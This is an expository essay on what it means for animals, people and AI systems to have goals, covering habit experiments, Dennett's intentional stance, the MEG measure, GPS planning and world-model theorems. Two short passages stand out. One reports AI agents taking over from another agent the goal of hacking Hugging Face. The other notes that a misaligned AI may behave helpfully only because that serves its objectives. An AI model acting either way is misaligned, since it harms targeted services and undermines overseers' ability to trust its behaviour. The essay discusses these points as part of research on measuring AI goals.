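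The amount of practice alone does not determine whether an animal's behavior is habitual or goal-directed. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that rats that can press a lever freely for long sessions may form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. When pellets were available only during a 30-second tone, rats were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, since they pressed less for devalued pellets. In another experiment, rats formed a habit if they could earn a pellet during every tone, but not if they earned one during only half of the tones, despite the same total number of rewarded presses. Bouton suggests that animals attend less to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. Unexpected rewards or new surroundings can restore goal-directed control after a habit has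 formed.

A habit is behaviour that was learned because of its outcome but no longer adjusts when the value of that outcome changes. A rat that learned to press a lever because pressing brought food still presses, in one sense, because pressing tends to bring food. But once pressing is a habit, the rat would have pressed today even if the food had become worthless to it. Whether it presses for the sake of food therefore depends on whether we are explaining today's behaviour or the weeks of learning that produced it.

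### The search for habits in people

Experimenters have found it surprisingly hard to turn people's actions into habits in the laboratory. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported succeeding with people who had pressed keys for snacks over three days. These people kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, whereas people with only one day's practice cut back. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes five later attempts to show that practice has this effect, two of which repeated the 2009 experiment.

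| Task | People | Less practice | More practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid electric shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Pressing pedals to avoid unpleasant noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Pressing keys for coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Pressing keys for snacks, in New York | 64 | 1 day, about 1,900 presses | 3 days, about 8,600 presses |
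| Pressing keys for snacks, in Amsterdam | 51 | 1 day, 16 blocks | 3 days, 96 blocks |

All five attempts failed. In the shock experiment, people learned to press a left or right pedal to prevent a shock to the wrist on that side, and then the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one side. Responses on that side fell by an average of 74%, compared with 2% on the other, and extra practice made no significant difference. The noise experiment gave a slight hint of an effect, but the group with the most practice adjusted as well as the group with the least.

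Two other teams repeated the snack experiment and also found no effect of practice. But in both studies most people kept pressing for the snack they had just eaten, even after one day of practice, and the researchers concluded that the task creates habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people were still pursuing a goal. Nobody had to eat the snacks right away, so someone who felt full might reasonably want to earn more for later.

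To test this, they replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that were worth money, and later announced that one of the two would now cost money. Most of their 107 students adjusted, and three days of practice had no more effect than one. The students who kept pressing tended to give ratings suggesting that they had missed or misunderstood the announcement. In the two snack studies, too, people were more likely to keep pressing if eating had reduced the snack's appeal less.

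So someone who keeps doing the same thing after a change may still be acting for a goal, because the change may not have altered what they wanted or believed. Kenton and colleagues allow for this by requiring that the mouse be aware that the cheese has moved.

Other recent results are mixed. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used contingency degradation to test for habits in people and did not detect any. But according to Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, people fall back on practised responses when they have to answer very quickly, and respond flexibly when they have more time. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a phone game in which longer training produced habits, but the more engaged players, who had more practice and more rewards, were more likely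 to remain goal-directed. People do seem to form habits, but the amount of practice is a poor predictor of when.

### The rain dance

People who dance to bring rain are dancing for the sake of rain. But dancing does not tend to bring rain, so Wright's first condition is not met, and no one can dance because of a tendency that does not exist. The woman who pours petrol into her glass, thinking it is gin, raises the same problem. On Wright's analysis as it stands, none of these people is pursuing the goal they seem to be pursuing.

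An obvious repair is to replace the fact with a belief, and say that people dance because they want rain and believe that dancing tends to bring it. The fact can still matter when the belief is true. Farmers water their crops because they believe that water helps crops grow, and they believe this because it does.

Experiments on rats support a similar change. Balleine and colleagues describe studies in which rats fell ill once after drinking sucrose. They cut back on pressing a lever for it only if they had tasted it again before the test and found it unpleasant. Until then, the sucrose had lost its appeal, but the rats had not had a chance to find out. (This depends on how close the action is to the reward. When rats had to perform two actions in a row, one bout of illness reduced the second action straight away, but the first fell only after they had tasted the sucrose again.)

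Kenton and colleagues' definition handles the rain dance better than Wright's, because it depends on what the dancers would do if dancing had different effects, not on whether dancing works. They would presumably stop if they learned that dancing kept the rain away, so they meet the definition. But they would have to learn this. If they always danced until it rained, every dance would end in rain, and they might go on dancing whatever effect dancing really had, though they would still stop if someone convinced them that it was useless. The definition therefore still depends on belief, because it requires agents to be aware of a change.

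A belief and a desire can also cause an action in the wrong way. Donald Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement that would satisfy the desire, but he did not loosen his hold in order to drop the man. His movement fails the test of adaptation because, unlike what the dancers do, it does not depend on which action he thinks would work. If he had believed that tightening his hold would drop the man, the thought would have unnerved him just as much, and his hold would still have loosened.

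Replacing fact with belief also narrows the account. Wright's original conditions could apply both to a rat that has learned what a lever does and to a bacterium that follows a food gradient. The rat may have something close enough to a belief, but the bacterium probably does not. Someone could keep the original conditions for simple organisms and use beliefs for the rest, but "for the sake of" would then mean different things in the two cases. The account may also be circular. If a desire for rain is just a state that makes people act for the sake of rain, it does not help to define acting for the sake of rain by that desire. To avoid this, a theory has to explain what beliefs and desires are without relying on the idea of a goal.

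## Goals as the best prediction of what a system does

It is hard to define beliefs and desires separately. We can take a man's standing under a tree as a sign that he believes it is raining, but only if we assume he wants to stay dry. To infer that he wants to stay dry, we have to assume he believes the tree will shelter him. Daniel Dennett described this circularity in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and proposed that we credit a person, animal or machine with beliefs and desires together, and that we are justified if doing so predicts its behaviour well.

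### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we work it out from the thing's physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer intended, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time on its dial, whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the steps:

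1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose. Mostly these will be truths that matter to it and that it has had a chance to learn.
3. Work out what it ought to want, such as food, comfort and survival.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Suppose a mouse can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. Almost anyone can predict which way it will go without knowing about its brain or training. Or suppose an experimenter trains a mouse to take four steps forward and press a bar with its nose, then moves the bar an inch further. Dennett expects the mouse to take a fifth step to reach the bar, whereas a mouse that had learned only a series of bodily movements would take four steps and jab its nose into empty air.

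The stance can be useful even when it does not single out one action. By 1971 the best chess computers were already so complex that their own designers could not predict their moves from the program. An opponent could still narrow down the computer's next move by asking which moves were good, since in a typical position perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit.

Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires just means being reliably predictable in this way. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) adds that a system qualifies "whatever its innards". *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) uses a similar definition for AI, calling something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. A robot may therefore be an agent while it is working and a piece of metal when someone recycles it.

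Dennett's test does not let in everything, because attributing beliefs and desires to an object must give us new power to predict what it does. We could explain why a lectern stays where it is by supposing that it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there. But we already knew that the lectern would stay put, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The same reasoning excludes the marble in the bowl, since anyone who knows about gravity learns nothing more about its path by supposing that it wants to reach the bottom.

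Engineers who understand a thermostat don't need to credit it with desires. Martians with a perfect command of physics might not need to credit us with desires either. If they could predict every movement of our bodies from the positions of particles, would we have no goals from their point of view?

Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something real. They can predict the exact finger movements a stockbroker makes on the telephone when he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Unless the Martians see what these movements have in common, they miss a pattern that exists whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions.

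### Why the means have to fit the goal

Even if we know that the mouse wants cheese, fears the cat and can see both, we can predict where it will go only if we assume that it will do what suits those desires and beliefs. Dennett points out that without this assumption we could not rule out its doing something "utterly stupid", and so could not predict its behavior at all.

On this account, a system with goals tends by definition to behave in ways that suit them. If nothing a system did ever suited a supposed goal, that goal would never help to predict its behaviour, so the system would not have it. Korinek and Balwit describe a particularly close connection. They suggest that, given the environment, we can work out an agent's actions from its goals, except where several actions are equally good, and infer its goals from its actions.

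Dennett requires a system's actions to fit its beliefs and desires, but the actions need not succeed. The woman who mistook petrol for gin did what suited her desire and her belief, so the intentional stance predicts what she did. The fit need only hold in general. Dennett would still credit a mouse with beliefs after someone had tricked it into a stupid one. He starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers his estimate as mistakes appear. If there are too many mistakes, the predictions become unwieldy and it is better to return to the design stance.

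Behaviour can fit a goal however it comes about. Davidson describes a climber who wants to be rid of the man on his rope and believes that loosening his hold would achieve this. He does loosen his hold, as his desire and belief would lead us to predict, but he does it out of nerves. Dennett could reply that the climber's behaviour on other occasions shows what he is like when he acts deliberately. But correctly predicting this one movement does not show that he made it in order to achieve the goal.

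Dennett also admits that the intentional stance cannot explain rationality, because it assumes that the system is rational. If someone asks a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred will say thirty-five. We can predict this from the stance by assuming they know the answer and want to get it right, but that does not explain how they manage to multiply.

### Agents and devices

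Dennett left it to judgement how well a goal has to predict a system's behaviour, and what that prediction should be compared with. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the intentional stance as increasingly useful for describing AI agents, and calls for definitions of goal and belief precise enough to measure. Its example is an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face. Another AI agent had given them this goal, so nobody could have predicted it from a human operator's intentions.

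Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They compare two hypotheses about a system. If it is a device, some rule links what it senses to what it does. If it is an agent, it has a goal and usually takes an action that is best for that goal. Each hypothesis covers many possibilities, so they average over all the rules or all the goals on their list. They also allow agents to make mistakes at any rate. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

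P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Whether a goal is the best way to predict what a system does depends partly on whether the goal is simpler to describe than the mechanism. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near 20 °C". Describing the neural network that chose moves for AlphaGo as a device takes a vast list of numbers, but it is easy to say that it wants to win at Go.

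Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal could be any of the balloons. A device reacted only to its last move and the kind of square in front of it, so there were 24 possible situations and more than 100 trillion possible rules.

| What the triangle did | Probability that it was an agent |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Almost 0 |
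| Went straight to a balloon | 0.999 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Almost 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Almost 0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | Almost 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |

The slow route to the balloon still counts as an agent's because few simple rules would have led there. But several of the results depend on which possibilities the observer allows. The triangle that changed direction looks like an agent only if agents can switch goals; otherwise, the device hypothesis would be the better explanation. The list of goals did not include avoiding walls, so the observer could not explain the triangle that turned at walls as an agent trying to avoid them.

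The calculation gave a probability of 0.92 that the random triangle was a device, though neither hypothesis predicted its moves well. Guessing that all four moves were equally likely would have done slightly better than either. The device hypothesis got the higher probability only because the calculation included no third option.

Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability depends on what the observer already knows and how much the observer can compute. If the observer had unlimited computing power, a "device" could be a program that works out the best route to a balloon. The device hypothesis would then predict almost as well as the agent hypothesis, however long the triangle went on behaving like an agent. Dennett's Martians would be in much the same position. One remedy is to give less weight to programs that take a long time to run.

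### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness on a scale instead of sorting systems into two categories. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a particular goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does.

In their simplest example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can tell which. They calculate MEG in four steps:

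1. Choose a candidate utility function. Here it is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not.
2. For every average utility that the mouse could achieve, find the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in all other ways. Entropy is a measure of randomness, which gives the method its name. These policies cover every level of competence and assume nothing else about the mouse.
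3. Find the policy among these that best predicts what the mouse does. Its score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the mouse's actual choices.
4. Subtract the score of random guessing.

In symbols, for a policy π and a utility function U,

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ (log π′(d | s) − log(1/n)) ]

Here π′ ranges over the policies from step 2, d is the action the mouse takes when it observes s, and n is the number of actions it could have taken. The sum is over all the mouse's decisions, and E_π is the average over what happens when the mouse follows π.

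When the mouse makes a single choice between left and right, each policy from step 2 has it head for the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), where β measures how rational the mouse is. When β is 0, the mouse is equally likely to go either way, and as β increases, it becomes more likely to head for the cheese.

Now take a mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The policy that predicts it best also gives heading for the cheese a probability of 0.8, which makes β equal to log 2. With natural logarithms, its score is

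0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

Random guessing scores log 0.5, or −0.69, so MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A perfect mouse always does what the best policy predicts with certainty, which scores 0, so its MEG is 0.69. The same calculation covers other mice:

| How often the mouse heads for the cheese | Score of the best prediction | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | −0.50 | 0.19 |
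| Half the time, at random | −0.69 | 0 |
| 20% of the time | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| Never | 0 | 0.69 |

MEG measures how much a particular goal helps to predict a system's behavior, not how predictable the system is. A mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but it scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese, because it finds the cheese only half the time and no level of desire for cheese predicts its choices better than a coin toss. The same mouse scores 0.69 for the goal of being on the left.

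### Scale, limits and the mouse that runs away

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG has three properties. First, it does not depend on the scale of the utility function. This matters because utilities of +1 and −1 represent the same preference as +2 and −2. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would improve the prediction score of a perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, even though the mouse had not changed. MEG avoids this because it covers every value of β, so halving β cancels out the doubling.

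They also prove that MEG has a lower and an upper limit. It is never below 0, because the random policy is always one of the candidates. It is at most log n for a single decision with n options, and the limits for separate decisions add up, so a mouse that makes ten choices between left and right can score up to 6.9. This fits the interpretation that MEG measures the evidence that a policy is goal-directed and not random, since a mouse choosing at random would find the cheese ten times in a row only once in 1,024 attempts. But it also means that a score of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between left and right, is only a tenth of the maximum for ten such choices.

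Finally, a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. A mouse cannot affect the weather, so all its policies do equally well at bringing sunshine. Step 2 therefore leaves only the random policy, which predicts the mouse's behavior no better than random guessing.

In the last two rows of the table, a mouse that never goes to the cheese scores as high as one that always does. This follows from the proof about scale, which covers multiplication by negative numbers. Multiplying by −1 turns a desire for cheese into an aversion to it. MacDermott and colleagues defend the result by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a system's performance is to be an accident, and that missing the cheese every time is no more likely to be an accident than finding it every time. They also suggest a simple correction, making the score negative whenever a system does worse than random, which would give the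 mouse that avoids the cheese a score of −0.69.

Even with the correction, MEG has no separate place for what the mouse believes, unlike Dennett's account. It is based on what the mouse's choices actually lead to. Suppose a draught always carries the smell of cheese to the wrong side. A hungry mouse that follows the smell will miss the cheese every time and get the same score as a mouse that hates cheese. Someone taking the intentional stance could credit the two mice with different beliefs and desires. So MEG is closer to the success reading of correspondence, although it does not require a system to succeed very often.

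### Searching for a goal

Researchers often don't know which goal to test. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues calculate MEG for a class of utility functions and take the highest score. This score depends heavily on the class they choose. If the class includes goals about the system's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the system's goal could be to do exactly what it does. They therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would reveal little.

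One test of the search used a simulated world of 40 squares, with a cliff along one edge and wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. The goal was made easier by counting more squares as reaching it. When MEG was measured against the goal for which a policy was optimal, it fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three, and was 18.9 with four, since success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. But when a neural network was used to find the goal that best predicted each policy, MEG stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that left out the other squares predicted it better than the goal for which it was optimal.

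They also prove a result about instrumental goals. If a mouse's choices affect its hunger only through whether it gets cheese, its highest MEG score for any goal about cheese is at least as high as its highest score for any goal about hunger. So MEG cannot show that the mouse wants cheese only to satisfy its hunger, unless the mouse has some other way of getting food.

Any such score also applies only to the circumstances in which researchers measure it. As long as the ice stays the same, a mouse that follows the smell by reflex gets the same score as one that works out where to step. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises a similar problem for AI. A system with the wrong objectives may behave helpfully because doing so serves those objectives, so good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more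 capable. MacDermott and colleagues suggest changing the environment and measuring MEG again, an approach similar to Kenton and colleagues' tests. A goal that the system really has should still predict what it does after the change.

### No cheese, mozzarella and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard raise several objections to measures like this. First, they imagine the maze without the cheese. Every path is then equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random behaves just like one doing its best to find it. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it would count any agent as goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

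But MEG is 0 in this case, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. They reply that no behaviour could score higher there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true only in the sense that none of them provides evidence of a goal. The more serious problem is that MEG can miss a goal the system has. A mouse searching an empty maze may badly want cheese, like Scheffler's cat waiting for a mouse that does not exist, and MEG will not detect that desire. MacDermott and colleagues allow for this, saying that a lack of evidence for a goal need not mean the goal is absent. Researchers could also watch the same mouse in a maze that does have cheese.

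Another objection is that it is unclear how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, one kind of cheese, or any cheese, and it may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. Experimenters can settle some of these questions by offering a choice of cheeses, but there will always be finer descriptions they have not tested. The cliff experiment strengthens this objection, because its search found a goal narrower than the one the researchers had used to produce the policy.

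Dennett would probably deny that every question about exactly what a system wants has an answer. People can want a two-egg mushroom omelette with French bread because language lets them specify it, and putting a desire into words sometimes makes it more specific than it was. If someone orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many, they have to invent a preference. A mouse may have no preference between two versions of its goal if the difference never affects what it does.

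Dennett also thinks that more complicated systems leave less room for rival descriptions. The same simple thermostat could control the water level in a tank, so little about it makes temperature its goal. If we gave it eyes to see people shivering, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, it would be hard to find anything other than temperature that it could be trying to control.

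In Rajcic and Søgaard's third case, two mice in the maze decide at the same time, and each can see what the other decides. If they are competing for the cheese, the best choice for each depends on what the other does. When one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to guess whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The diagrams that MacDermott and colleagues use do not allow two decisions to depend on each other. Researchers can use game theory instead, but they then have to assume that the mice are cooperating or competing, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

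Dividing time into short steps would remove the circle, since each mouse could then react only to what the other had just done. Researchers could also treat the second mouse's policy as part of the first mouse's surroundings and calculate MEG as before. The result would apply only to a mouse facing that particular rival, and might change if the rival learned. This seriously limits the use of MEG among people or large groups of AI agents, though MEG may still have a definite value even when it is hard to calculate.

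### Whether the measure can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these problems that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They think that a score reflects only how a system relates to the framework used to model it, and that several sets of goals may predict the same system's behavior equally well in different contexts.

Dennett agrees that two sets of beliefs and desires can predict someone equally well. But he maintains that, although the "decision to adopt the intentional stance is free", how well it would succeed is a matter of fact.

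These measurements can be objective even though they are relative to a frame of reference. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) also argues that any measurement of agency has to be relative in this way, and that a science of agency should take this into account. A car's speed is relative too, yet two people who measure it against the same road should agree. Similarly, once researchers have stated the maze, the choices and the utility function, the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 whoever does the calculation. They can also compare it fairly with another mouse in the same maze.

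Rajcic and Søgaard are right, however, that we can't say how goal-directed a system is unless someone specifies a goal. Taking the highest score over many goals does not avoid the problem, because someone still has to choose which goals to include. They accept that the measures can be useful if researchers are open about these assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings, so their position is closer to that of MacDermott and colleagues than their conclusion suggests.

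People still disagree about what a goal is. Someone who thinks that a mouse either wants cheese or does not, regardless of what anyone could predict from that, would say that 0.19 measures only how much evidence the mouse's movements provide that it wants cheese.

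## Goals and plans represented inside the system

If it is simply a fact that a mouse wants cheese, something about the mouse must make it a fact. Many philosophers and early AI researchers expected this to be something inside the mouse. On their view, a system has a goal only if it represents an end and uses that representation to select means. The mouse wants cheese if something in its head stands for having cheese and it picks its steps by working out which ones would get it the cheese.

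This is a demanding version of the guidance reading, and it easily handles cases that were difficult for the accounts based on behaviour. People can represent matches in a house that has none, or making gold from lead, which no one has ever done, so a goal need not exist or be reachable. Scheffler's cat is waiting for a mouse, not for cream, because it represents a mouse. Davidson's climber represents being rid of the other man, but the representation only unnerves him, and he does not use it to select anything.

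Using a representation is harder to define. In a sense, a thermostat's dial setting represents 20 °C, and the thermostat compares the room's temperature with it. But the thermostat has only one response to a cold room and no information about what that response does, so it cannot select among means. One of the first AI programs plainly does select means using information about their effects.

### Means-ends analysis

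Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon developed the General Problem Solver, or GPS, in 1957. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) presents it as a way to explore both general problem-solving mechanisms and how people solve problems. The core of the program deals only with objects, differences between objects, and operators that change one object into another. It contains no facts about any subject, so programmers add a package of details for each kind of task. The 1963 version had packages for symbolic logic and for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. Each package includes a table that links every kind of difference to operators that may reduce it.

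GPS works by means-ends analysis:

1. Compare the current state with the goal, and stop if they match.
2. Pick the largest difference, using a ranking that the programmers supply.
3. Look up an operator that reduces this difference.
4. If the operator does not apply yet, make its preconditions a subgoal and go through the same steps for that.
5. Apply the operator, and start again from the new state.

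GPS stores each goal and subgoal as a separate structure in the computer's memory and works on one at a time. Depending on the result, it moves down to a new subgoal or back up to the goal above.

Newell's guide follows the program through a small problem in logic, which is to turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The online summary *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* prints a trace in which GPS solves it in 16 goals. In outline, it goes like this:

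- R is on the wrong side, so GPS swaps the two sides and gets "(if not P then Q) and R".
- The left side has an "if" where the goal has an "or". GPS considers a rule that would apply only if there were already an "or" there. To use it, GPS would first have to turn the "if" into an "or", and it rejects this subgoal as no easier than the one it started from.
- It tries another rule, which turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q".
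- P and Q are in the wrong order, so it swaps them. The result matches the goal.

The rejected rule shows how the method could loop without the check on difficulty. GPS would try to change the "if" in order to apply a rule it had selected only to change the "if", and it could keep setting the same subgoal forever.

### When one goal undoes another

A solver that uses means-ends analysis can also undo its own work. Gerald Sussman described an example with three blocks. C sits on top of A, and B is beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, and the solver may move only one block at a time. If it treats "A on B" and "B on C" as separate goals and finishes one before starting the other, it has to undo the first to achieve the second.

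| What the solver does first | Moves | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Gets A onto B | C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 5 |
| Gets B onto C | B onto C, B to table, C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 7 |
| Considers both goals together | C to table, B onto C, A onto B | 3 |

In the first row, the solver puts A on B and then has to take it off, because B can't move while A is on it. A solver that never undid a goal it had achieved would get stuck in either of the first two rows. Later planning programs avoid the problem by mixing steps towards different goals.

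Each move in the table is a sensible means to the subgoal the solver is working on at the time, but the seven moves together are a poor way to build a tower of three blocks. So a system can represent its goal and choose every step to achieve that goal or part of it, even if the steps together don't suit the goal very well.

### The principle of rationality and the stability of plans

Newell later tried to describe such systems without explaining how they work. In *The Knowledge Level* (1982), he proposed a principle of rationality: an agent will select an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. This resembles Dennett's intentional stance, but Newell also held that structures of symbols inside the system realise its goals and knowledge, as the list structures in GPS do. He could therefore hope to explain how a system manages to be rational, whereas Dennett assumes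 that it is.

The principle is an idealisation. Anyone who knows the rules of chess knows enough to work out the best move, but no one can do the calculation. The principle can also select a bad action when an agent has several goals. In Sussman's puzzle, it selects putting B on C because that achieves one of the goals at once, although it is a bad first move. Newell added that an agent with two goals will select actions that serve both, if there are any, but this helps only if the agent can see far enough ahead to identify them.

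Newell's agent chooses afresh at every moment, based on its goals and knowledge. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people also have intentions, which he understood as stable, partial plans. Someone who decides to fly to Boston next month doesn't reconsider the decision every morning, and she turns down a dinner at home that conflicts with the trip without weighing one against the other. Her plan is partial because she hasn't chosen a flight yet, so she still has to think about means. Bratman thought people need such plans because they have little time to deliberate and have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves.

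Someone can want both to be in Boston and to be at a dinner that conflicts with the trip, but her intention, unlike her desires, settles which she will do. The stability of intentions also makes an agent's goals harder to infer from its behaviour. If a slightly better flight turns up after she has booked, she may ignore it because reconsidering is not worth the trouble. An experimenter who made only small changes like this, and watched for her to adapt, might wrongly conclude that she was following a habit.

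### Skill without a stored plan

In the 1980s, several AI researchers, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, began to doubt that skilled behaviour requires goals and plans to be represented inside the system. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) summarises Brooks's view as being that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action without explicit representations. Brooks's laboratory built a robot called Herbert that collected drinks cans from offices. One part of Herbert found a can and parked the robot in front of it, but sent no message to the arm, which began to reach whenever the wheels stopped turning. No part of Herbert represented the goal of collecting cans or a plan for doing so.

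Philip Agre and David Chapman made a similar case with Pengi (1987), a program that played a video game in which bees chase a penguin through a maze of ice blocks. The penguin can crush a bee by kicking a block into it. The bees move unpredictably, so a detailed plan would soon be out of date. Pengi had no map of the maze. It identified things by their role in what it was doing, such as the block it was pushing or the bee that was chasing it, and chose its next move from what was visible at the time. Agre and Chapman thought that people do make plans, but use them much as they use directions from a friend, which they have to interpret as they go along.

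Someone who thinks that goals must be represented could reply that Herbert's and Pengi's goals, like the thermostat's, were in their designers' heads. But Pengi responded to far more than a thermostat does, and a player watching the screen would have good reason to say it was after the bees. Later research also supported Brooks's position, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. Some trained "model-free" agents, which have no built-in component for predicting what their actions will do, handle a wide range of tasks.

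### What an agent with many goals has to know

Richens and colleagues asked whether such agents have really done without a world model, and proved that agents with enough different abilities have not. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of moving between states do not change over time.
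- The agent is a policy that takes in a goal and everything that has happened so far, and returns a definite action.
- Goals are sequences of subgoals, each to be reached now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also offer a choice between sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A perfect agent has δ = 0.

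Given only the agent's policy, one can then estimate the probability p that an action in one state leads to another, with an error no greater than

√[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a mouse on ice keeps its footing with probability 0.75, but we do not know this. We give it a goal that it can achieve either by keeping its footing at most r times in 20 attempts or by keeping it more than r times. The goal requires a different first action for each option. When r is 14, the chances are 0.38 and 0.62, so a perfect mouse chooses "more than 14". When r is 15, they are 0.59 and 0.41, so it switches to "at most 15". From the switch at 15 out of 20, we get 0.75. An imperfect mouse may switch a little early or late, and the error bound allows for this.

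The bets also show why the world cannot serve as its own model here. The mouse has to commit itself with its first action, before making any of the 20 attempts, so looking at the ice as it goes along comes too late.

The estimate gets better as the agent's goals get longer. For p = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.20 at depth 11 and 0.065 at depth 101. Long goals can also make up for a poor success rate. If an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible rate on goals of depth 1,001, the error is at most 0.061. For rare events, the error can still be large compared with the probability being estimated, so an agent can be competent without knowing much about them.

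Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents the theorem did not cover, because each agent failed completely at some goals. They trained these agents on records of random behaviour in randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

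An agent that cares only about the next step, by contrast, needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any of the probabilities from its policy. Agre and Chapman's Pengi played one game and chose one move at a time, and Herbert, from Brooks's lab, had one job. Neither could take on a new goal of 20 steps, so the theorem does not imply that either contained a world model. It does count against Brooks's larger claim that intelligence in general does not need one, at least if intelligence includes the ability to pursue many different goals.

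### What an agent needs to know to adapt

An earlier theorem concerns agents that keep one goal while conditions change, as the mouse does in Kenton and colleagues' tests. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) worked out what a system must know to adapt well to every change of a certain kind.

One example is a doctor who sorts patients by risk. The doctor moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment on the new patients. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

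Richens and Everitt represent a decision problem as a causal network with one decision and one utility function. The agent must cope with changes to any variable in the network, and with random mixtures of these changes. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent learns which change has occurred, and that the best decision depends on the conditions. For almost every such network, a perfect agent's decisions then reveal the whole causal structure behind the utility, including variables that the agent never observes. To recover this structure, an algorithm mixes two changes in varying proportions and finds the proportion at which the agent's decision changes. If the agent is slightly imperfect, the algorithm recovers an approximate model that may leave out weak causes.

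They also prove the converse, that anyone with the causal model can work out good decisions for all these changes. Adapting well and knowing the causes therefore require the same information.

Adapting to new conditions takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a disease and a fever always appear together. Richens and colleagues show that an agent could pursue any goal in that environment without knowing which causes the other. But if every patient in a new ward gets a drug that lowers fever, a doctor who doesn't know which causes the other can't tell whether the patients are still ill.

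The theorem is narrower than the paper's title might suggest, because it assumes that the agent's decision affects utility directly, not by changing the world. That is true of a doctor who only classifies patients, but not of a mouse whose step changes where it ends up. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, but they do not prove it. The theorem also assumes an agent that can cope with every possible change, which no real agent can. They suggest that an agent able to handle fewer changes would still have to know some of the causes.

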